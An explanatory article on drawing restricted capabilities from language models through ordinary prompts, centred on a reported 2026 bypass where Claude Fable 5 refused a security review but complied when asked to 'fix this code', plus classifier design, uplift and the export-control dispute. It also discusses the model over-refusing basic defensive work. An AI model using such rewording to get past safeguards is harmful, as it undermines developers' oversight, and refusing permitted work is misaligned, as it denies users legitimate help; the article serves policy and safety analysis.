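# Eliciting restricted capabilities from language models through ordinary task prompts

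## Restricted capabilities and why ordinary requests can reach them

A restricted capability is something a language model can do that its developer tries to withhold from some or all users. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and code, and some of the skills they pick up, such as finding serious flaws in software, would help an attacker. A developer can keep such a model to itself or release it with safeguards, which are measures that withhold restricted capabilities. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of asking that gets an answer the safeguards should have blocked. Some bypasses take long, peculiar prompts, while others look like everyday work, such as a request to repair a piece of code.

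In June 2026, the American company Anthropic released one model as two products: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 for a vetted group of cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards (The Hacker News, 2026). In its launch announcement, Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Fable 5 has the same underlying skills, but Anthropic reported in the same announcement that it made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tests when its safeguards were set to block. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so they show how Fable 5 responds to direct requests but not to indirect ones.

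Most of the public cases concern software security, which has its own vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a repair that removes the flaw. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with a unique identifying number. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that affected a very widely used logging component. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about and so have not patched.

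### The layers of safeguards

Fable 5's new safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Other developers restrict similar capabilities. The main ones belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says these developers' cyber risk policies focus on the same two dangers: models that let people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves.

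The most direct remedy would be to remove the capability, either by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by trying to make a finished model unlearn it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) gives several reasons why neither is enough. Much of the relevant knowledge is also used in medicine or defence, so thorough filtering would make the model less useful to legitimate users. A model can also learn a skill by combining material that looked harmless item by item, and a modest amount of further training may restore what the model unlearned. These methods are still largely experimental for cyber skills.

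Developers therefore rely more on training a model to refuse. They train it to imitate examples of good responses, including refusals. People or other AI systems then compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This changes what the model tends to do but does not necessarily remove what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum says that current safety training modifies surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities intact. Researchers have undone refusal training with surprisingly little further training, sometimes a few dozen examples. That is far too little to teach a difficult skill from nothing, so the model must already have had the skill.

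A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges risky, without changing the main model. Some classifiers are general language models that follow written instructions, and others are specially trained on labelled examples. Another kind, the linear probe, needs less computing power and detects patterns that suggest risk in the main model's internal computations. Running a language model as a classifier takes computing power and delays the answer. A smaller model costs less to run but makes more mistakes.

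When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system hands it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. At first, the system handed over most biology and chemistry requests, whether or not they were dangerous. By August 2026, according to a later post, Anthropic had narrowed that classifier so that it would flag many fewer harmless requests. A tester who receives a competent answer therefore cannot conclude that the safeguard failed without checking which model wrote it.

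Access rules screen users instead of requests. Mythos 5, for example, is meant for users the developer has vetted. Vetting is slow, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fabricate credentials and that affiliations change. It also notes that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements, and so lose a tool they could have used for defence.

The last layer is a review of traffic after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests that may not look alarming individually. The review cannot retract an answer, but it lets the developer respond to the pattern and improve the classifiers. It also requires storing conversations that users might prefer nobody kept. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the security term "defense in depth" for these layers, because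 each is imperfect and the company relies on the combination.

### Why a repair request can reach a restricted capability

Capabilities are hard to restrict in part because many are dual use, meaning the same skill can serve protective or harmful ends. In a July 2026 post on its safeguards, Anthropic called all security capabilities dual use. Mozilla used an Anthropic model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and an attacker would have needed the same skill to find them first. The security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out that those flaws are now fixed and will never again be available to attackers.

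A programmer or a model has to recognise a flaw to fix it, so a request to make code safe includes an unstated request to find out what is unsafe about it. If the user has already identified the flaw, the model adds only the fix, but if the user hands over a large body of code and asks for whatever repairs it needs, most of the work is discovery. A developer that prevented its model from recognising flaws at all would have a poor programming assistant.

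A repair also reveals roughly where the flaw was, because anyone who compares the code before and after can see which lines changed. Security workers knew this long before language models, since every public patch reveals the same information. Defenders used to have some time after a patch was published, because working backwards from it took experience and hours of reading. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, argues that AI has made that work much easier. Still, finding a flaw doesn't provide a working exploit, and Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits even where it permits some vulnerability finding. A repair request may therefore elicit part of what the developer restricted while the safeguards still block the rest.

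A classifier often cannot tell why someone is making a request, because it sees only the text of the request and perhaps the conversation around it. The maintainer of a program and a thief who has copied its code can send identical requests, and the same repair is correct for both. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identified this as a classification problem because looking for vulnerabilities with a model is not in itself misuse, so even a developer that monitors every request may fail to tell the legitimate ones from the malicious. Context, such as who is doing the work and with whose permission, would settle the matter. Without it, a developer can only make its classifier stricter or more lenient. A stricter classifier stops more attackers but also stops more harmless requests from people trying to fix their own code. Anthropic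 deliberately accepts some of these false positives as a safety margin.

### Uplift and the public baseline

Press coverage of bypasses tends to confuse whether a request got past a safeguard with whether the answer helped anyone do something they could not already do. The June 2026 report on Fable 5 shows why the two should be kept separate. Researchers got past a safeguard, but by Anthropic's account weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. If a developer has misjudged what to restrict, a permitted answer may also give an attacker a great deal of help even though no safeguard failed.

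Uplift is the name for that help. It measures how much better someone does with the model than with the public baseline alone, the baseline being the tools, information and weaker models that anyone can already use. As a difference:

uplift = (success rate with the model and public tools) − (success rate with public tools alone)

Dividing the first rate by the second, instead of subtracting, gives uplift as a ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bypass makes a model answer every request on two tasks, and that people with both these answers and public tools succeed in 30% of their attempts at each task.

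| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model answers | 100% | 100% |
| Success with the model and public tools | 30% | 30% |
| Success with public tools alone | 25% | 2% |
| Uplift as a difference | 5 points | 28 points |
| Uplift as a ratio | 1.2 | 15 |

In a thousand attempts, the model adds about 50 successes on task A and 280 on task B, but a test that only counted answers would score the two tasks the same. Both relative and absolute uplift are worth reporting, because either can mislead alone. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold but adds only nine successes per thousand attempts, which may be trivial for petty fraud and very serious for an attack on a power grid.

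A report of uplift also needs to describe the people tested and the test conditions. The same model might add 28 points for novices and nothing for experts who would have succeeded anyway. The time limit matters too, because a model that cuts a month's work to a day shows no uplift in a test that gives everyone a month. The Frontier Model Forum observes that company policies focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the well-resourced groups that could do the most damage. It also leaves open how to weigh a little help to very many people against a lot of help to one.

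The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical bypass that leads a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, an attacker would have gained a lot from this, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so an attacker would gain nothing from the same output.

### Marginal risk in company policies

The baseline reflects a wider idea, marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds beyond what existed without it. Marginal risk depends partly on uplift, which measures success at a task, but also on who would attempt the task and how well society can defend itself. Kapoor and colleagues published the best-known statement of the idea for AI in February 2024, during a dispute over open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Critics had pointed out that such models could produce accurate information about dangerous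 pathogens. The reply was that the same information was already on the internet, so a model's ability to produce it did not by itself show any added danger.

Under their framework, an analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, and only then presents evidence of the marginal risk that open models add. Next, the analyst considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against and states what remains uncertain. They applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They rated the marginal risk as low for automated vulnerability detection, because attackers had long had other tools, and as considerable for faked intimate images, because open models let non-experts make images that had once taken skill.

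The low rating for vulnerability detection reflects when it was made, and the method of comparison has held up better. The rating rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By August 2026, OpenAI had reported that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the company's policy, "critical" includes a model that finds zero-days and builds working exploits for many well-defended systems without human help.

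Frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards, now commonly compare what a model adds with what existing tools already allow. Amazon's threshold for cyber risk, for example, requires material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that the same actor could not use existing tools to cause the same harm at that scale or for that cost.

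The frameworks use different baseline dates. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed date helps developers detect risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose five companies in turn each release a model that adds 4 points to attackers' success rate over whatever was public before. Each can truthfully report a small uplift, though the success rate rises by 20 points in total. Measured against a fixed baseline from before the first release, the fifth model's uplift would be the full 20 points. However, a fixed date may lead a developer to withhold something that anyone can get elsewhere, which inconveniences its users and hardly slows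 an attacker.

Anthropic's policy tries to account for both views. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. In the current version, the company argues that overall risk depends on several developers, and that if only the careful ones paused, the least careful would set the pace. In exchange, the company publishes regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the policy to mean that these reports should be candid even about a model that is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the danger from competitors' models.

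In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the companies' cyber thresholds and found that many were only weakly connected to empirical evidence and relied heavily on capability tests or narrow scenarios. The thresholds are also vaguely worded. Policies use terms such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but none of the cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum tabulates defines the term with a number, so each company has to decide for itself whether a rise from 25% to 30% would count.

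## The "fix this code" report on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and shut it down three days later. Researchers at Amazon had reported that an ordinary request to repair code got past the model's safeguards, and the US government had responded with export controls. The researchers' report is unpublished, and most public information about it comes from Anthropic, which disputed its importance, and from one outside expert to whom Anthropic showed it.

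### From release to return

Anthropic expected people to look for bypasses. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal bypass, meaning one that works across a whole class of harmful tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

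*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what came next, drawing on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon's researchers found the bypass within days of the launch, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was handling the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies.

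Other accounts describe Amazon's role differently. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised only general concerns about advanced models. It is also unclear whether Amazon ran the test on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

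On Friday, June 12, the administration pressed Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An official told Axios that the talks began early in the day and lasted hours. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cited a "national security threat" without further details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a government licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States.

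American export rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the model could not remain available, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

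The United States had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", since these powers were not designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Gizmodo reported that the letter also did not mention cybersecurity, so the government's technical reasons must be inferred from officials' remarks.

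Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier meant to block the reported technique. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

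### What the researchers tested

The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. Her account, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the main public description of the method.

The researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus on open-source code with known CVEs and on new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked the models to "review the code for security issues", Fable 5 refused. It complied when they then asked the models to "fix this code". Further manual work produced scripts for testing the patches.

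The refusal shows that Fable 5's safeguards covered this sort of work when someone asked for it openly. Moussouris says that what followed "is not a guardrail bypass", because repairing code is a normal defensive task. But it was a bypass in the ordinary sense, because rewording the request got the researchers something close to what the model had just declined to provide. Anthropic also calls it a bypass, although it agrees with Moussouris about the danger. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could also use the same process to spot weaknesses.

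When the code contains a known CVE, the researchers can check the model's answer against a public record, but the model may have read that record in training and be recalling the flaw instead of finding it. A model cannot recall a flaw that someone has just planted in new code, though such a flaw may be easier to notice than one that has survived years of expert review. Separate results for the two kinds of code would be informative, but neither Moussouris nor Anthropic has given any. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

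On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had reviewed a demonstration that identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". That description fits the CVEs but not the planted flaws, which nobody outside the research team could have known about. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris's post mentions only scripts that test patches.

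These descriptions may refer to the same thing. Programmers often confirm that a patch works by writing a test that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. Such a test is close to a proof of concept, a small piece of code that shows a flaw is real. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code in a multistage process".

The accounts differ on who did the work. Anthropic writes that the model produced the demonstration, while Moussouris describes a manual process with several steps. If skilled researchers did much of the work, a novice might have got much less from the same answers. If the model wrote a working demonstration with little help, the bypass allowed not only flaw-finding but also exploit-writing, which Anthropic tries harder to block. Anthropic still classed the whole episode as a borderline case, in which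 the model did routine defensive work that its safeguards normally block out of caution.

### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence that the bypass did little harm was a rerun of the reported tasks on other models. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also produce the single exploit demonstration. The eight it listed were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

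This is good evidence that the particular outputs in the report gave little uplift. Anthropic had said on June 12 that other public models found these flaws without a bypass. One of the successful models, Opus 4.8, is Fable 5's fallback for flagged requests. Another, Kimi K2.7, comes from a company outside the reach of American export controls.

The comparison is weaker evidence of how the models rank. Anthropic wrote that the weaker models "could" find the flaws, but did not give success rates or the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that Fable 5 finds a certain flaw in nine attempts out of ten and a weaker model finds it in one out of ten, so that both could find it. If the attempts are independent, someone who runs the weaker model ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success, which may be good enough if the answers are easy to check. If each answer takes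 an expert a day to check, the stronger model is much more useful. Anthropic also did not describe its prompts or say how much code each model had to search. A model given a short file containing a flaw has an easier job than one that has to find the file first.

Easy test items also hide differences between models. If all the flaws were minor, and some were already in the training data, strong and weak models could be expected to score about the same. Mythos is known for finding flaws that experts had missed for decades and for combining several into an attack, and the reported items tested neither ability. Amazon's researchers had also given the same code to Mythos. A close match between Mythos and Fable 5 would normally suggest that the repair request gave access to most of the underlying skill, but it would be weak evidence if the items were easy.

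The biggest unanswered question is what else the request could have elicited. Mowshowitz, who thinks the controls were a serious mistake, fairly states the objection that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the worry is that the bear got out. He replies that nothing had escaped here, because Fable 5 was doing what a coding assistant should do. He also proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Testers would take valuable, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the repair request and others using the weaker models. The difference in their success would measure uplift directly. Anthropic's June 30 account describes no such trial, so its conclusion that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities"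 is well supported for the code in the report but remains an inference for other code.

Separately, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

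### The government's case for the controls

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a June 13 post, which Tom's Hardware covered in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and added that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

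Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. It made an exception for Fable 5 only because of the model's safeguards, so a bypass within days of launch gave officials a reason to worry before they knew what the bypass could produce. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison, which considered only what the model had given the researchers. The government was worried about the most it might give someone else.

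Evidence that the bypass reached those greater capabilities would make the argument much stronger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Nobody has published a demonstration of this, and the claim conflicts with what Moussouris read. Kahn also concludes from her description that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, finding several flaws and linking them into an attack without human help.

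In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he said the government makes its own assessments of advanced models and pointed to the department's AI testing centre. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review. If the centre assessed the bypass before June 12, its results would be more useful than anything now public, but Kessler did not present any.

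The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident", and that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused a fix. These accounts are partly compatible, since Anthropic could have been willing to repair the safeguard but not to take the model down in the meantime. Mowshowitz argued that the company should have withdrawn Fable 5 at once and disputed the evidence afterwards, because defying the White House was unwise.

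The administration was not a neutral judge of Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused contract terms that would let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government then labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. Sacks had accused the company of using fear to get regulation that suited it. He denied that any of this influenced the export controls.

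Officials also had security concerns beyond the repair request. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Part of the distrust concerned Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos to secure their software. The government had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Amazon report may therefore have prompted the controls without being their only cause.

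### Anthropic's and Amazon's positions

Anthropic objected most strongly to the standard the order implied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow bypass, so a rule that one such finding justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The administration could answer that it meant the rule only for models at or above the level of Mythos. Even so, nobody currently knows how the developers of those models could comply. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say none exist. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a law with a transparent process and a technical basis.

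The company had a lot at stake because it had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed to list its shares, and its newest product was off the market. It also ran the comparison with other models itself and chose the outside expert who saw the report. None of this makes its results wrong. Other researchers could check much of the work if they had the test code, since most of the weaker models are available to anyone.

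Amazon has not published the report or publicly confirmed that its staff did the testing. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon has competing interests. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. It also sells cloud services to the government and to many companies that a serious cyberattack could harm, and it was one of the first organisations to use Mythos to secure its own systems. After the dispute, Amazon joined Anthropic and others in drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses.

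### Objections from security professionals

Moussouris accepted that the request worked but thought blocking it would be a mistake. Defenders repeatedly find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she called help with that cycle the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. The prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so in her view no developer can remove the capability without making its model worse at repairing software. The programmer Willison (2026) agreed, writing that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

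She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", but within weeks Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the specific technique in nearly all cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, the kind of drawback she had predicted. Blocking one technique also does not show that the classifier can catch every other repair request that would reveal a flaw.

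Moussouris also drew on her experience with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013, it added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered people who reported vulnerabilities or responded to attacks. She was in the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. She expected the Fable 5 order to do similar harm to defenders without hindering attackers, who could turn to foreign and open models. She thought many of these would match Fable and Mythos within months.

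Moussouris has a professional interest in tools that find and repair flaws, and Anthropic selected her as a reader. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her had worsened relations. Her politics do not affect what the report contains. The more serious limitation, which publishing the report would remove, is that hers is the only outside reading.

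On June 15, dozens of security professionals called on the government to lift the controls in an open letter to Lutnick. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the security company Corridor and formerly of Facebook, organised it. About 100 people soon signed, including staff at Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that they already used other models for the same work. They listed GPT-5.5, recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi among those that could do similar reviews. They argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly. They also thought Fable 5's safeguards were, if anything, too strict. Security workers had joked on launch day about how much basic defensive work the model refused, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity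 experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

The signers' experience with these tools makes their view of what other models can do more credible. But Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so the letter does not independently confirm the report's contents. Many signers also depend on such models in their jobs, and some work for companies that compete with Anthropic or do business with it.

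The letter also conflicts with Anthropic's claim, repeated on June 30, that no other model matches Mythos 5 at this work. If the signers are right that models of this class are not unusual, the case for strict controls is weak, but so is much of Anthropic's case for keeping Mythos 5 from the public. If Anthropic is right, a bypass that reached the model's full abilities could be very serious, and the defence of Fable 5 depends on showing that the repair request did not reach them. The rerun on weaker models cannot show which view is right, because all the models could do the tasks it used.

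### Questions from Congress

Lawmakers mostly asked for evidence. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, released by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had tested other public models against the same standard. They also asked about the military-intelligence regulation Lutnick had used, and what facts he had relied on to find a risk of military-intelligence use. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, partly defended the administration. He said it was right to treat advanced cyber capabilities as a national security issue but warned against cutting off allies and the defenders of critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*.

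Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting advanced models may sometimes be justified, but he called on Congress to write a transparent process with consistent standards into law. He also said that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised questions about its motives. Warner had a political interest in criticising the decision, as a member of the opposition party, and a legislator's interest in having such decisions made under statute rather than through private letters. Members of the president's own party were also asking for the reasoning behind the decision, so these interests do not explain the whole reaction.

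On August 4, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration again. Warner's office published the letter with *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators acknowledged that officials may have been responding to real security concerns. They asked how the government would distinguish isolated bypasses and fixable weaknesses from capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk, and how it would apply the same test to developers with comparable models. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

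## How Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests

In early July 2026, days after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should block and allow. The classifiers do not always follow the list, but it helps show more exactly how far the repair request in the Amazon report got.

### The four categories

The list sorts cybersecurity work into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic uses these categories to decide whether to allow, monitor or block a request.

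Prohibited use covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as sabotaging a power or water system, or writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Some prohibited work also has legitimate uses. For example, security teams sometimes practise evading detection tools to test their own defences. Anthropic still prohibits help with this because real attackers do it often and it can cause great harm.

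High-risk dual use covers everyday security work such as writing exploits and penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems. Because this work imitates an attack and the classifier cannot verify who is asking or whose permission they have, Fable 5 blocks the whole category until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Fable 5 blocks both high-risk and prohibited work for ordinary users, but vetted professionals may get help with high-risk work, though not with prohibited work.

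Low-risk dual use is work that more often serves defence. It includes scanning public systems to see what services they run, and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic says it expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them.

Benign use has little or no potential for abuse. It includes debugging, installing patches and investigating a break-in. If a classifier blocks one of these requests, Anthropic counts the block as a probable false positive. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is also benign, but debugging malware is prohibited, even though both involve reading the same code.

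The cyber classifiers do not cover some other misconduct, such as cheating in games and online fraud without malware, though separate classifiers block some of it.

### Where finding and fixing flaws fall

Repairing code is benign if the flaw is simple or someone has already identified it. Finding a flaw is low-risk dual use if other models can find it, and high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find it. Anthropic calls the high-risk kind "high-uplift vulnerability finding".

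A request to repair a long program could therefore fall into any of three categories, depending on what is wrong with the program. The user may not know what is wrong when asking, and a classifier cannot determine it from the request alone. A classifier that also processes the answer can identify the flaw the model found, but cannot determine from the answer whether other models would have found it. Anthropic's July post does not explain how its classifiers determine this.

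The boundary also moves as other models improve. Suppose that in July only Fable 5 can find a certain flaw, so its classifiers should block the answer. In September, another company releases a public model that can find it too, and the same request now belongs in the low-risk category. Anthropic reasons that once many models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too, because blocking the request would no longer keep the vulnerability from attackers.

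This rule builds the public baseline into the safeguard, so Anthropic would have to keep testing other companies' models to apply it accurately. A careless competitor could loosen Fable 5's restrictions by releasing a powerful model without safeguards. If every developer followed the same rule, each release would give the others a reason to permit more.

Anthropic also describes the restricted flaws as very complex ones that typically only top security experts can identify. For now, the two descriptions may cover much the same flaws. They will diverge if several public models come to match the best experts, because a flaw could then be hard for nearly every human but easy for most models. A request involving such a flaw would be allowed under the first description but blocked under the second.

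### The safety margin

A classifier cannot separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so its developer has to choose which mistakes to make more often. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and most harmful requests score above 60, but a few score as low as 40. Blocking only requests that score above 60 would miss those few. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch them, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60. This range is the safety margin. In practice, it overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use, which is why Fable 5 blocks many requests that Anthropic does not find very worrying.

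Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It did so because a missed request could do more damage with a more capable model, and because it wanted to offer Fable 5's other abilities to the general public. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that this would frustrate some users and said it aimed to reduce false positives later.

Mowshowitz defended the choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos, so the practical alternative to handing up to 5% of sessions over to Opus was for everyone to use Opus all the time, rather than to hand over only 1%. He still wanted the company to work towards 1% and then 0.1%.

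His argument is convincing for most users, who rarely encounter the classifiers, but less so for security workers, who encounter them constantly. Security workers gain little from Fable 5's release if nearly all their requests go to Opus, and Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity work.

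### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

A wide margin also makes some bypasses less dangerous. Someone who gets only a little way past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of bypass by what they reach:

- A minor bypass reaches the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour beyond it, but not the core harmful behaviour that the classifiers are there to stop.
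- A narrow harmful bypass elicits some specific harmful behaviour and nothing else. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, because the narrowness limits what an attacker can do.
- A universal bypass elicits a whole class of harmful behaviour.

On June 30, Anthropic rated every bypass of Fable 5 reported by then as minor and said nobody had found a universal one. For the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, that rating fits the July categories well. Weaker models could find the same flaws, so finding them was low-risk dual use.

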